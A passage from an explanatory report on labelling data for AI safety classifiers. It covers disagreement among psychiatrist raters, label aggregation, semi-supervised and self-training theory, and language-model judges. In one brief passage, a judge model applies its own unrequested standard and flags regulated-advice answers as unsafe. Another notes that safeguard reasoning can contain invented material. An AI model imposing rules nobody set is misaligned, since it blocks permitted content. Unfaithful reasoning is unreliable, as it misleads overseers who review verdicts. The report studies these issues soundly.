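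The experts disagreed most on some of the most serious topics. Their disagreement averaged 0.598 points on responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on self-harm, compared with 0.461 on attention-deficit disorder. Jafari and colleagues single out suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, although disagreement was slightly higher, at 0.602, on responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The difference between suicide and attention-deficit disorder is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points.

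Agreement was worse than chance on boundaries, which covers how clearly a response states the limits of an AI. Alpha falls below zero when ratings of the same response differ more than ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. That happened here because two of the psychiatrists used different parts of the scale. Rater C gave 92 percent of responses a 2, while Rater A's marks were spread over 3, 4 and 5. When A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96 percent of cases, barely more often than C gave a 2 to other responses. The two had different standards for what counts as adequate, rather than opposite rankings of the responses.

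Interviews after the rating showed that C gave high marks only to responses that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not pass itself off as therapy. Neither had misunderstood the task. They would probably have agreed on the narrower questions of whether a response reminds the user that it comes from an AI and whether it points to professional help. Someone would still have had to decide which of the two the policy should require.

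Jafari and colleagues found a distinct clinical outlook behind each psychiatrist's ratings. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and mostly passed those that would not, even if they did little good. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe reply a failure if it was so cold that the user closed the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed culture and personal circumstances, which an AI usually has no information about. If A gives a response a 4 and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, a score neither would defend.

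### How much clinicians agree

Other groups of clinicians have done both better and worse. The measures in this table differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Source | What clinicians judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight qualities of a response, from 1 to 5 | ICC 0.087 to 0.295 |
| *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) | How concerning a chatbot's behaviour was | ICC 0.31 |
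| OpenAI | Whether a response was desirable or undesirable | 71 to 77 percent, not corrected for chance |
| Bentley and colleagues | Suicide-risk conversations, using a 30-item form | Alpha 0.77 |

OpenAI's figures come from a review in which psychiatrists and psychologists assessed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses to serious mental-health situations. The company calls the agreement "fair". How far it exceeds chance depends on how many responses the clinicians found desirable, which OpenAI didn't report in its announcement. If each clinician approved half of them, chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each approved 80 percent, chance would produce 68 percent agreement, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

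Bentley and colleagues got much higher agreement, probably in part because they asked clinicians about the chatbot's behaviour. The clinicians checked, for example, whether it had asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when it needed to, rather than giving it a mark for empathy. They also trained together beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. However, all six worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, and may share habits that clinicians elsewhere lack.

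Even so, one of the three clinicians disagreed with the other two on 25 percent of the ratings. The most common disagreement between two clinicians was also the most extreme, with one choosing "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The scoring rule may explain this, because a single serious failing puts a conversation in the worst category for that topic. Two clinicians who differ on one item can therefore end up at opposite ends of the scale.

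### When the raters come from different groups

Experts who share a profession, an employer or a country may agree partly because nobody with a different view was asked. Aroyo and colleagues designed the DICES dataset to show differences in raters' views. They recruited 123 people in the US, aiming for equal numbers across age and ethnic groups, and had all of them rate the same 350 conversations. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

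Trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34 percent of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30 percent (about 105 conversations), with the reverse on 4 percent (about 14). This split is far too lopsided to be random error. The experts also wrote the guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying a stricter policy than the one the crowd had in mind.

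Demographic groups also differed. Oesterling and colleagues trained a simple rule-based model on each group's majority labels and compared the rules. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and changed the subject. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Most groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority called safe, and a labeller trained on the majority's labels would not reflect those objections.

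The method's rules can make a conversation count as unsafe but never as safe, so it would miss a group that is more relaxed than the majority. With only 350 conversations, some of the rules may also be due to chance. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using the results to predict what any individual thinks.

### Telling random from systematic disagreement

Extra labels help only with random disagreement, so a developer needs to know how much of the disagreement is systematic. Aroyo and colleagues admit that they could not fully separate sincere differences of belief from noise in their data. Several checks are useful, though none is conclusive alone.

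The most direct way to tell random slips from systematic disagreement is to give experts some of the same cases again a few weeks later. Suppose two experts hold identical views, but each slips at random on 10 percent of cases. They will agree with each other on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of cases, and each will agree with their own earlier labels equally often. If the experts instead match their own earlier labels 95 percent of the time but each other's only 75 percent, most of their disagreement is systematic. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study rated each response only once, so nobody knows how consistent each psychiatrist's ratings were.

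The next check is whether one expert is consistently stricter than another. If two experts differ only by accident, each should be the stricter one about equally often. Rater A scored above Rater C in 52 percent of the psychiatrists' comparisons and below in 15 percent, which random slips can't explain. An even balance is less informative, because one expert may be stricter about suicide and the other about drugs, so that their differences cancel out in the total. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison for each kind of case.

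Interviews can reveal the reasons, as they did for the boundaries ratings, but people often explain their decisions with reasons they thought of later, so Oesterling and colleagues infer each rater's rules from the labels alone. In tests with language models as raters, they also removed whatever had supposedly triggered an "unsafe" label from the texts and checked whether the verdict changed. A developer can try this by hand with experts. If adding a reminder that the user is talking to an AI raises C's mark and leaves A's unchanged, the interviews correctly identified the cause.

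### What a panel of three can settle

Many projects ask three experts and go with the majority. Suppose that 60 percent of all qualified experts would call a case unsafe, and that a developer picks three of them at random. The majority says "safe" if all three do, or if exactly two do:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352

The panel therefore disagrees with most of the profession about 35 percent of the time. A single expert would do so 40 percent of the time, so adding the other two helps very little. The table gives the chance that most of the panel says "safe" for other panel sizes and levels of consensus.

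| Experts who would say "unsafe" | One expert | Three | Five | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |
| 75% | 25% | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |

Panels reliably remove occasional mistakes on clear cases but are bad at settling contested ones. If experts would split 60 to 40 on 60 of the 300 cases in a seed set, a majority vote of three experts will give about 21 of those 60 the label that most experts would reject. The seed set may then give a labeller near-identical cases with opposite labels.

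A small panel also makes it hard to see how contested a case is. If the profession splits 60 to 40 on a case, three experts chosen at random will all agree 28 percent of the time, and in nearly a quarter of those instances they will agree on the minority view.

### Remedies and who favours them

Oesterling and colleagues propose a different remedy for each cause of disagreement. Raters who misread the task need better training and quality control, an ambiguous policy needs clearer wording, and differences in values call for a discussion about whose views should count. They admit that the last two causes are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

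Sharper rules and joint training worked well for Bentley and colleagues, who want to clarify their definitions further. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents handle risky tasks, is also encouraging. Its six annotators agreed on the definitions beforehand, could see them while labelling, and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.742. Jafari and colleagues are sceptical of going much beyond their own 90 minutes, because experts who discuss cases for long enough may learn to conform. But Bentley and colleagues' results suggest that Jafari and colleagues gave up on sharper rules too early, at least for factors like boundaries, where the experts were looking for different things that a form could list separately.

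In adjudication, someone settles the disputes that remain after the experts have labelled independently. *AURA-Eval* assigns this to a group of reviewers and keeps the original labels on record. For most of *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, two annotators discuss their differences, and if they still disagree, a senior researcher decides. In its last stage, three annotators vote, and the senior researcher decides only when all three give different answers, which happened in 4.2 percent of 3,600 cases. This requires little adjudication, but the majority decides every two-to-one split.

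Some projects have one accountable person decide the labels from the start, as when a single psychiatrist labelled the suicide-risk posts for *Beyond the Flag*. This is likely to make the labels more consistent, and it gives people someone to question about them. But the AI labeller copies that person's leanings along with their expertise. If Rater C had decided alone, nearly every response would have scored 2 on boundaries, while with Rater A, hardly any would have scored below 3.

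Statistical methods are designed to improve on a simple vote by estimating how reliable each rater is. The best known, introduced by Dawid and Skene in 1979, starts with a guess at the true labels, estimates each rater's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. This works well when every case has a correct answer and some raters are careless, but when experts differ in outlook, it is prone to rating a lone dissenter as incompetent.

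The choice of method can change the results greatly. Soni and Demner-Fushman used MACE, a method of this kind, to combine their students' labels. By majority vote, 3.6 percent of the AI answers contradicted the patient's notes, but by MACE, 14.0 percent did. The choice affected the ranking of the 28 AI systems much less. Labels may therefore be good enough to rank systems but not to estimate how often errors occur.

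Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, keep each annotator's labels separate during training. Their model has a shared core that processes the text and a separate output for each annotator, and it combines the outputs by vote only at the end. On seven tasks, covering hate speech and six emotions, it predicted the majority label as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels. The spread of its outputs also predicted annotator disagreement better than standard measures of uncertainty did. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group, which worked better than either majority voting or one model per annotator.

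*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) also models each annotator, but lets the developer decide whose judgments count. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women with given backgrounds. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description, predicts how each would label the new case, and combines the predictions into a verdict. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries for a toxic-comment classifier, their choices changed 14 percent of its verdicts.

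These methods need far more labels than most expert panels can supply. In one of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' datasets, 18 annotators labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each. If three experts supply 300 labels each, that is probably too few to train a separate model of each expert. A developer can still record how the experts voted, such as two to one for "unsafe", but a split among three people is a very rough estimate of how the profession is divided.

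The remaining option is to send contested cases to people, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues and Jafari and colleagues both recommend. It suits rare and serious cases best. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians split on roughly a quarter of ratings, and if the system sent on that share of 100,000 conversations, people would have to review 25,000. The reviewers would also disagree with one another for the same reasons as before, so they need a rule for cases where they can't agree.

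### Settling disagreement or preserving it

People who want to settle disagreement point out that a system must either show a crisis line or not, and that two users who write the same message should get the same treatment. Some of the disagreement is also plain error, such as when raters judge the wrong part of the conversation, and nobody benefits if a labeller learns to imitate that.

Those who would preserve the experts' disagreement mostly accept that a decision is necessary. Gordon and colleagues say that no classifier can satisfy everyone and that someone has to choose. They object to choosing by majority vote before anyone has looked at who disagrees and why. Jafari and colleagues add that averaging several clinical outlooks creates a new policy that nobody chose and applies it to the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

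Preserving the experts' disagreement also shows the developer which cases are contested, and lets them reuse the labels after a policy change without paying for new ones. One objection is that this only works if the labels differ because the experts hold different views. With three experts, it is often impossible to tell a principled objection from a mistake. Someone also has to turn the differing labels into a decision, and if nobody does so openly, an engineer will do it by setting a cut-off score.

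For a seed set of a few hundred cases, a team can preserve the experts' disagreements and still settle on final labels. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) proposes that experts first record their labels separately, with no pressure to agree, and that the team then chooses a final label and documents how it did so. This takes little more work than adjudication alone. The team can correct misreadings and rewrite ambiguous questions, and a named person can decide the disputes about values. If the policy later requires chatbots to remind users that they are talking to an AI, the labels of an expert like Rater C will still be on file.

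## When unlabelled cases help: the theory of semi-supervised learning

Once the experts have settled their labels, a developer has a few hundred judged cases and perhaps 100,000 unjudged ones. *Semi-supervised learning* trains a classifier on both. The unjudged cases have no labels, but a large pool of them shows how cases are distributed: which posts are near copies of one another, which kinds are common, and where the gaps between kinds fall. This information helps the classifier predict labels only if a case's position in the distribution is related to its label, which the developer has to assume.

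Without such a link, the pool is almost useless. Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, describe a simple model in which the process that produces cases is unrelated to the rule that labels them. In that model, even a million unlabelled cases do not change the best estimate of the labelling rule. Mey and Loog also cite a proof that the pool can do harm. For a broad family of classifiers, there is always some possible set of true labels for the pool that would make the semi-supervised version worse than one trained on the labelled cases alone.

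Whether a link is likely depends partly on the direction of causation. Schölkopf and others argued in 2012, in an argument Mey and Loog retell, that unlabelled cases can help when the label causes the features but not when the features cause the label. An illness causes its symptoms, for example, so patterns in the symptoms can reveal the illness. Safety labels can be of either kind. Suicidal intent affects what a person writes, so a pool of posts may well contain traces of it. But whether an ad breaks a rule depends on the ad and the policy. A company could change the policy without changing any ads, so even a large pool of ads doesn't show which ones break the rule.

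### The cluster assumption

The usual link between unlabelled cases and correct labels is the *cluster assumption*, that cases close together in the data have the same correct label. In the version Seeger proposed in 2000, two cases should share a label if a path through regions with many cases connects them. Two scam messages with hardly a word in common can therefore belong to one cluster if a chain of intermediate versions connects them. A weaker assumption, that nearby cases tend to have similar labels, underlies many ordinary classifiers, including the Gaussian process used for the 47 percent estimate for US jobs.

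Rigollet (2018), in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, puts this into mathematics. Let p(x) be the density of cases at position x, and choose a level λ. The region where cases are plentiful is

Γ(λ) = {x : p(x) ≥ λ}

This region consists of separate connected pieces T₁, T₂ and so on, called clusters. Let η(x) be the probability that a case at x is harmful. The assumption is that within each cluster, η(x) is either at least 1/2 everywhere or below 1/2 everywhere. A cluster may contain both harmful and harmless cases, as long as the same label is more likely throughout.

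The method that follows from this is simple. The developer estimates the clusters from the unlabelled cases, merges any that nearly touch, and gives every case in a cluster the majority label of the seeds in it. With n labelled cases, m unlabelled cases and well-separated clusters, Rigollet proves that

excess error ≤ Õ(m^(−α) / (1 − θ)) + e^(−n(θδ)²/2)

The excess error counts mistakes inside the clusters beyond those the best possible rule would make. The exponent α reflects how quickly the estimated clusters approach the real ones, θ is any number between 0 and 1, and Õ omits constant and logarithmic factors. The quantity δ is the smallest positive product of a cluster's share of all cases and the average gap between the probabilities of its two labels.

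When the unlabelled pool is very large, the term in m almost vanishes, and the rest of the bound falls exponentially with the number of labels, n. Under the cluster assumption, each halving of the bound therefore takes the same number of extra labels. The excess error of an ordinary classifier typically falls more slowly, at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n, so halving it takes two to four times as many labels.

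The formula is less useful for planning an actual seed set. With ten equal clusters in which 90 percent of labels agree, δ = 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08. If the developer already knows the clusters exactly, the bound is 2e^(−nδ²/2). This is 0.77 at 300 labels, which is almost no guarantee, and falls to 0.003 only at about 2,000. In practice, 300 labels would be plenty, because the majority of 30 random seeds in a cluster would be wrong less than once in a million times.

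Outside the clusters, the assumption doesn't constrain the labels, and Rigollet shows that unlabelled cases don't speed up learning there. When labels are scarce, it may be better to leave such cases unclassified. This is a problem for safety work because new kinds of harm will often start in these sparse regions. Lowering λ brings more cases into the clusters but makes the assumption stricter, and Rigollet leaves users to choose λ according to how much they trust the assumption.

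### The dispute over whether unlabelled cases help

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, concluded that unlabelled cases cannot improve the guarantee on how many labels a learner needs without very strong assumptions about the labels. They studied the worst case, in which the true labelling rule is the hardest one to learn in a given class.

Suppose every post has a severity score from 0 to 1, and experts call it unsafe above some cut-off. A million unlabelled scores show which scores are common, but only labels narrow down where the cut-off is. Ben-David and colleagues proved that, for simple rules of this kind, even complete knowledge of how cases are distributed would reduce the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor. They conjectured that the same holds for any class of rules.

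*Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) showed that this is roughly right for classes of limited flexibility but fails for some richer ones. In the paper's counterexample, each case is a list of yes-or-no features, and the correct label equals one of those features, but the learner doesn't know which.

Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, give an example with n features, one of which is "yes" half the time and the others hardly ever. The unlabelled cases show which feature varies. The label then either follows that feature or is almost always "no", and a fixed number of labels is enough to tell which, however large n is. Without the unlabelled cases, the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of n, so going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it. They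 also prove that unlabelled cases are useless if the labels may follow any pattern.

These results conflict less than their titles suggest. In the counterexample, the pool helps because the proof allows only certain combinations of cases and rules, which is a strong assumption. *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues, 2019) traces much of the disagreement to differences in set-up. Some positive results assume the learner knows the exact distribution of cases, which no finite pool can supply. Others change the set of problems as the samples grow. One example is *Unlabeled Data* (Singh et al., 2008), which found large classes of problems where the pool helps a lot. According to Göpfert and colleagues, the gap between groups in that work has to be wide enough for the pool to reveal it but too narrow for the labelled cases to do so.

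Göpfert and colleagues also construct fixed problems in which a finite pool of unlabelled cases makes the error fall faster, for instance at a rate of 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. At the faster rate, cutting the error to a tenth takes 10 times as many labels instead of 100 times as many. But they chose these problems to show that such a speedup is possible, and there is no evidence that a typical moderation task resembles them.

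Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, asked whether a method can get the full benefit of both kinds of data at once. They studied two round clouds of cases in d dimensions, one for each label, with centres at a distance s from the midpoint between them. Given enough data, the lowest excess error that any method can guarantee is proportional to

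e^(−s²/2) × d / (s·n + s³·m)

By this formula, one unlabelled case is worth s² labelled ones. At s = 0.5, four unlabelled cases are worth one labelled case, so a pool of 100,000 is worth 25,000 labels. At s = 0.1, one labelled case is worth a hundred unlabelled ones.

It follows that no method can beat both of two simpler approaches by more than a constant factor. One uses only the labelled cases, and the other finds the clouds without labels, then uses the labels only to decide which cloud is which. An improvement by a constant factor can still be worthwhile. On ten real datasets, Țifrea and colleagues found that a weighted average of the two classifiers could improve on both, as could self-training.

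When a developer has 300 labels and a very large pool of unlabelled cases, the pool usually determines most of the grouping, and the labels do little more than name the groups. This works very well if the groups match the experts' distinctions, but if they don't, the labels are unlikely to correct them.

### Self-training step by step

In self-training, a classifier learns from its own predictions. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, describe the standard procedure:

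1. Train a classifier on the seed set.
2. Run it over the unlabelled pool and record its prediction and its confidence for each case.
3. Turn the predictions above a confidence threshold into pseudo-labels, and move those cases into the training set.
4. Retrain the classifier on the seeds and the pseudo-labels together.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the pool is empty or no remaining case clears the threshold.

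The confidence threshold is there because a classifier that labels the whole pool at once and retrains on the result performs no differently from before. A high threshold admits fewer wrong labels but relies heavily on confidence scores that may be biased when there are few seed examples. Some versions start with the easiest cases and admit a larger share in each round.

Retraining minimises

average loss on seeds + γ × average loss on pseudo-labels + penalty for complexity

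where γ sets the weight of the pseudo-labels. Because seeds and pseudo-labels have separate averages, 300 seeds can hold their own against 100,000 pseudo-labels. If a developer puts everything into a single average, the seeds make up 0.3 percent of it, and a model can contradict the experts at almost no cost.

### How a model can correct its own pseudo-labels

A model retrained on its own guesses, called pseudo-labels, is often more accurate than the model that made them. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen when cases with wrong pseudo-labels have many correctly labelled neighbours. Two cases are neighbours if small permitted changes to both, such as slight alterations to an image, can make them identical.

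The proof needs two conditions. *Expansion* means that any small set V of cases from one class has a neighbourhood N(V) at least c times as large as itself, unless it already takes in the whole class:

P(N(V)) ≥ min{c × P(V), 1}

Here P is the share of that class. The pseudo-labels must be wrong on less than a third of each class, c must be above 3, and the condition must hold for every set no larger than the error in the worst class. *Separation* means that permitted changes reverse the correct label for at most a small share μ of cases.

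Wei and colleagues then train a model to fit the pseudo-labels, with a penalty whenever it labels a case and its altered versions differently. Their main theorem is

new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

where c may not exceed 1 divided by the worst class's error rate. If 10 percent of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong, c is 9 and μ is 0.1 percent, the new error is at most 2.5 + 0.2 = 2.7 percent.

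For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 harmful cases have the pseudo-label "safe", and that the new model keeps 60 of those mistakes. If it treats neighbours alike, it must also label all their neighbours safe, and with c = 9 the neighbourhood contains at least 540 cases. At most 100 of these have wrong pseudo-labels, so the model's labels must differ from at least 440 correct ones. The labels of a model that corrects every mistake differ from only 100 pseudo-labels. Fitting the pseudo-labels as closely as possible, while treating neighbours alike, therefore favours the model that corrects the mistakes.

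Under the theorem, some of the original error remains because small pockets of mistakes can persist. A pocket of 12 mistakes may have a neighbourhood of only 108 cases, perhaps 8 of them with correct pseudo-labels, so keeping the mistakes carries a smaller penalty than fixing them.

The guarantee depends on the consistency penalty, so it doesn't cover the plain five-step procedure. Wei and colleagues' evidence for the expansion condition also comes mainly from images. It is fairly easy to list changes to an image that don't affect its label, but there is no such simple list for text.

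### Wrong pseudo-labels and missing ones

Developers often start with a crude labeller, such as a keyword rule, that skips many cases. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) study a stronger "student" model trained on the labels from such a "teacher". They distinguish *pseudo-label correction*, where the student makes fewer mistakes than the teacher on the cases the teacher labelled, from *coverage expansion*, where the student does well on cases the teacher skipped.

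Correction needs many neighbour links between the correctly and the wrongly labelled cases of a class. The student must also fit the teacher's labels fairly well and be consistent across neighbours. Let α be the teacher's error rate on the class, below one half, and D the share of the class's labelled cases on which student and teacher disagree. The bound is

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c) + (2α / (1 − 2α)) × share of inconsistent cases

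Here, c measures how far sets of correctly labelled cases extend into the wrongly labelled ones, so it differs from the c of Wei and colleagues. If there are no inconsistent cases and D is below 1.5cα, the student is guaranteed to outperform the teacher.

For coverage expansion, sets of skipped cases must have enough neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled cases. Leaving out inconsistency again, the student's error on the skipped cases is then at most

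(D − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))

or a small minimum set size q, whichever is larger. With α = 0.10, c = 0.8 and D = 0.12, that is about 6 percent, on cases for which the student never saw a label. A further change brings the theory closer to practice. The results of Wei and colleagues require consistency under every permitted change, while Lang and colleagues also prove versions for students that merely agree with most neighbours of most cases.

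They tested the theory on film reviews. The teacher labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label if the two appeared equally often. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained language model's representation of the text. Paraphrases counted as neighbours. The error rates are the worst of five training runs.

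| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error where it gave a label | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error where the teacher gave none | 16% | 29% |
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The theory predicted which class would improve, since a tighter version of the bound was 5 percent for negative reviews and 37 percent for positive ones. This is a single task with a two-word teacher, and Lang and colleagues could only approximate the expansion. But the uneven result matters for safety labels, because a labeller's average accuracy could improve while its accuracy on the harmful class gets worse.

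The choice of student also matters. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier based on word counts could learn just the teacher's two words. It would then match the teacher perfectly, mistakes included, and be useless on the reviews the teacher skipped. The student corrects the teacher's mistakes only when it can't reproduce them without making others.

### Ten groups and thirty seeds

Much depends on the kind of mistake in the seed labels, as a small example shows. Suppose 10,000 cases fall into ten groups of 1,000, and experts label three cases in each group as seeds. Each seed has a 10 percent chance of being labelled wrongly, and each group takes the majority label of its seeds.

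If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of the seeds are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

Voting cuts the average error from 10 percent to 2.8 percent, or 280 cases. But a wrong majority mislabels all 1,000 cases in a group, so the error a developer sees will be 0, 10 or 20 percent and so on, never 2.8 percent. There is a 25 percent chance (1 − 0.972¹⁰) that at least one group gets the wrong label. With five seeds per group, the chance of a wrong majority in any one group drops from 2.8 percent to 0.9 percent.

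Suppose the experts misjudge an entire group, perhaps because they all judge the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. All three seeds are then wrong, so all 1,000 cases get the wrong label, and using thirty seeds would not change that. The group would also look unusually reliable because its seeds all agree, whereas a group's seeds disagree 27 percent of the time when errors are independent.

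Finally, suppose one group mixes 600 pieces of harmless fiction about violence with 400 real requests for help in harming someone. Whichever label the group gets, it will be wrong for at least 400 cases. If the majority of three random seeds sets the label, the group will be labelled "harmful" 35 percent of the time, even when the experts label every seed correctly, and all 600 pieces of fiction will then be mislabelled. On average, about 470 labels will be wrong.

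More seeds would reduce this number to 400 at best, and more unlabelled cases wouldn't help unless they revealed a gap between the fiction and the requests. If nothing in the data distinguishes the two, every case in the group has a 40 percent chance of being harmful. Rigollet's cluster assumption then holds, and the excess error can be zero even though 400 people who want to hurt someone are still treated as novelists. The developer needs better features or more context to tell them apart.

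Such a group is also hard to notice from its seeds. They would split 72 percent of the time, but two or three of nine ordinary groups with independent errors would be expected to split too.

### Confirmation bias

Self-training can reinforce wrong pseudo-labels when they have few correct neighbours. Suppose the seeds include harmless song lyrics but no threats written as lyrics. The first model marks 500 such threats safe with 97 percent confidence. That is above the threshold, so the threats enter the training set as safe examples, and the next model is even more confident that they are safe. This reinforcement of confident early mistakes is known as *confirmation bias*, and Amini and colleagues call it a snowball effect.

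Raising the threshold doesn't help with mistakes the model already makes with high confidence. If an expert later labels one of the threats correctly, that label is still outnumbered by 500 wrong ones. Amini and colleagues describe a partial remedy from image classification, a network with two outputs. One produces the pseudo-labels and the other trains on them, which makes it harder for mistakes to feed directly into the next round. But this can't add information that was missing from the seeds. The missed cluster effect in active learning has the same cause, but in self-training no expert sees any new cases.

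The conditions of Wei and colleagues help show when this danger is greatest. Their theorem requires pseudo-labels to be wrong on less than a third of each class, so the first model's sensitivity and specificity must both exceed two thirds. A model can fail this condition despite high overall accuracy. If 100 of 10,000 cases are harmful and the model misses 40 of them but makes no other errors, only 0.4 percent of all pseudo-labels are wrong, but the error on harmful cases is 40 percent and the theorem no longer applies.

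Expansion can also fail on a much smaller scale. If five of the 100 harmful cases have only each other as neighbours, their neighbourhood contains five cases, but the theorem requires more than 15. If the first model mislabels all five, they have no correctly labelled neighbours to help correct the errors.

### How well the assumptions fit safety judgments

The cluster assumption is most plausible for near copies, such as scam messages from one script or ads built on one template. The verdict rarely changes from copy to copy, so a few seed labels per template can be extended to many copies.

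The cluster assumption is much less plausible for groups that share only a topic. Without the photographs, the harmless and dangerous requests for train camera settings in MSSBench occupy the same position, so no assumption about clusters can separate them.

Graded policies cause a different problem, because they often draw a line through the middle of a continuous range. A classifier may find no gap in the data between people who are considering a method of suicide and people who are about to act. This is similar to setting a cut-off on a severity scale, where Ben-David and colleagues proved that unlabelled cases help little.

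Separation is probably the hardest condition to meet. "How can I tell if my partner is tracking my phone?" and "How can I track my partner's phone without them being able to tell?" share most of their words, but the first may come from a victim and the second from a stalker. A developer who treats such sentences as neighbours trains the model to ignore the difference. When Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims, they found that models are already prone to this.

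Restricting neighbours to paraphrases with the same meaning makes separation far more plausible, but it shrinks the neighbourhoods, which lowers c. In the earlier example, with 10 percent of pseudo-labels wrong and c = 9, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if μ is below 3.3 percent. With c = 5, the limit is 2 percent. Self-training might still help above these limits, but the developer would have no proof that it does.

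A developer can check for reversals by asking experts to label both members of 100 random pairs of neighbours. If no pair gets opposite verdicts, the reversal rate among such pairs is probably below 3 percent. The check takes 200 labels, most of a typical seed set. It also tends to understate μ, because μ counts a case if any permitted change reverses its verdict, and the experts see only one change per case.

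## Extending the labels with a language model

A classifier trained from scratch learns about harm only from the seeds. A language model has already learned roughly what counts as harm from its training text and its developer's safety training, and the experts' policy and labels only adjust what it has learned. This prior knowledge helps where the seeds have gaps. For instance, a language model will probably recognise a threat written as song lyrics even without a labelled example, whereas the self-trained classifier in the earlier example kept marking such threats safe.

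But the model also gives a verdict when the policy and the seeds don't settle the question, and that verdict looks like any other. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six language models judged whether AI-written answers were safe, including answers that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance. Unlike the others, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these advice answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. Some experts would agree, but the instructions didn't address this question, so each model applied its own standard.

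Small gaps can matter a lot when harm is rare. Suppose a policy settles 95 percent of cases, and of the other 5 percent, the model flags two in five that the experts would pass. False alarms then make up 2 percent of all cases, about the same rate as in the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, where most of the flags were wrong.

Developers can steer a language model in four main ways, and many systems combine them.

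| Method | What experts supply | Main cost | Where the model's own notion of harm remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text alone | A written policy | A large model processes the policy with every case | Wherever the policy is silent or vague |
| Policy with examples | The policy and a few dozen labels at most | Longer prompts for every case | In working out what the examples have in common |
| Fine-tuning | Hundreds to tens of thousands of labels | Collecting labels, and retraining when the policy changes | On kinds of case the labels don't cover |
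| Synthetic cases for a smaller classifier | Written rules, and perhaps checks on samples | Generating the cases, after which labelling is cheap | In the training examples themselves |

### Policy text alone

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of content, and returns a verdict with written reasoning. A traditional moderation classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled training examples, because it never receives the policy itself. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer can change the policy by editing the document, without collecting new labels or retraining the model.

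Labelling with a language model can take a lot of computing power. OpenAI uses a similar internal model called Safety Reasoner, and by October 2025 safety reasoning had taken up to 16 percent of all computing power in some launches. To reduce this in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. The system therefore can't catch harmful content that the classifiers miss. If they forward 95 percent of harmful cases and Safety Reasoner recognises 90 percent of those, the system catches 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 percent.

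OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which each model labelled texts under several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3 percent right and Safety Reasoner got 52.2 percent. A model's accuracy on each policy can be much higher than its score on this test. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, but with five policies and independent errors, a model that is right 86 percent of the time on each policy would score only about 47 percent.

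OpenAI made the larger safeguard model from gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model that scored only 32.5 percent. The extra training in applying policies therefore made a large difference. If a developer pastes a policy into an ordinary chatbot, the chatbot may not follow it closely.

The written reasoning helps a developer find mistakes, but it isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its verdict. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the developer's policy. Even when the reasoning cites the right clause, the model might have given the same verdict without that clause.

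### How detailed the policy has to be

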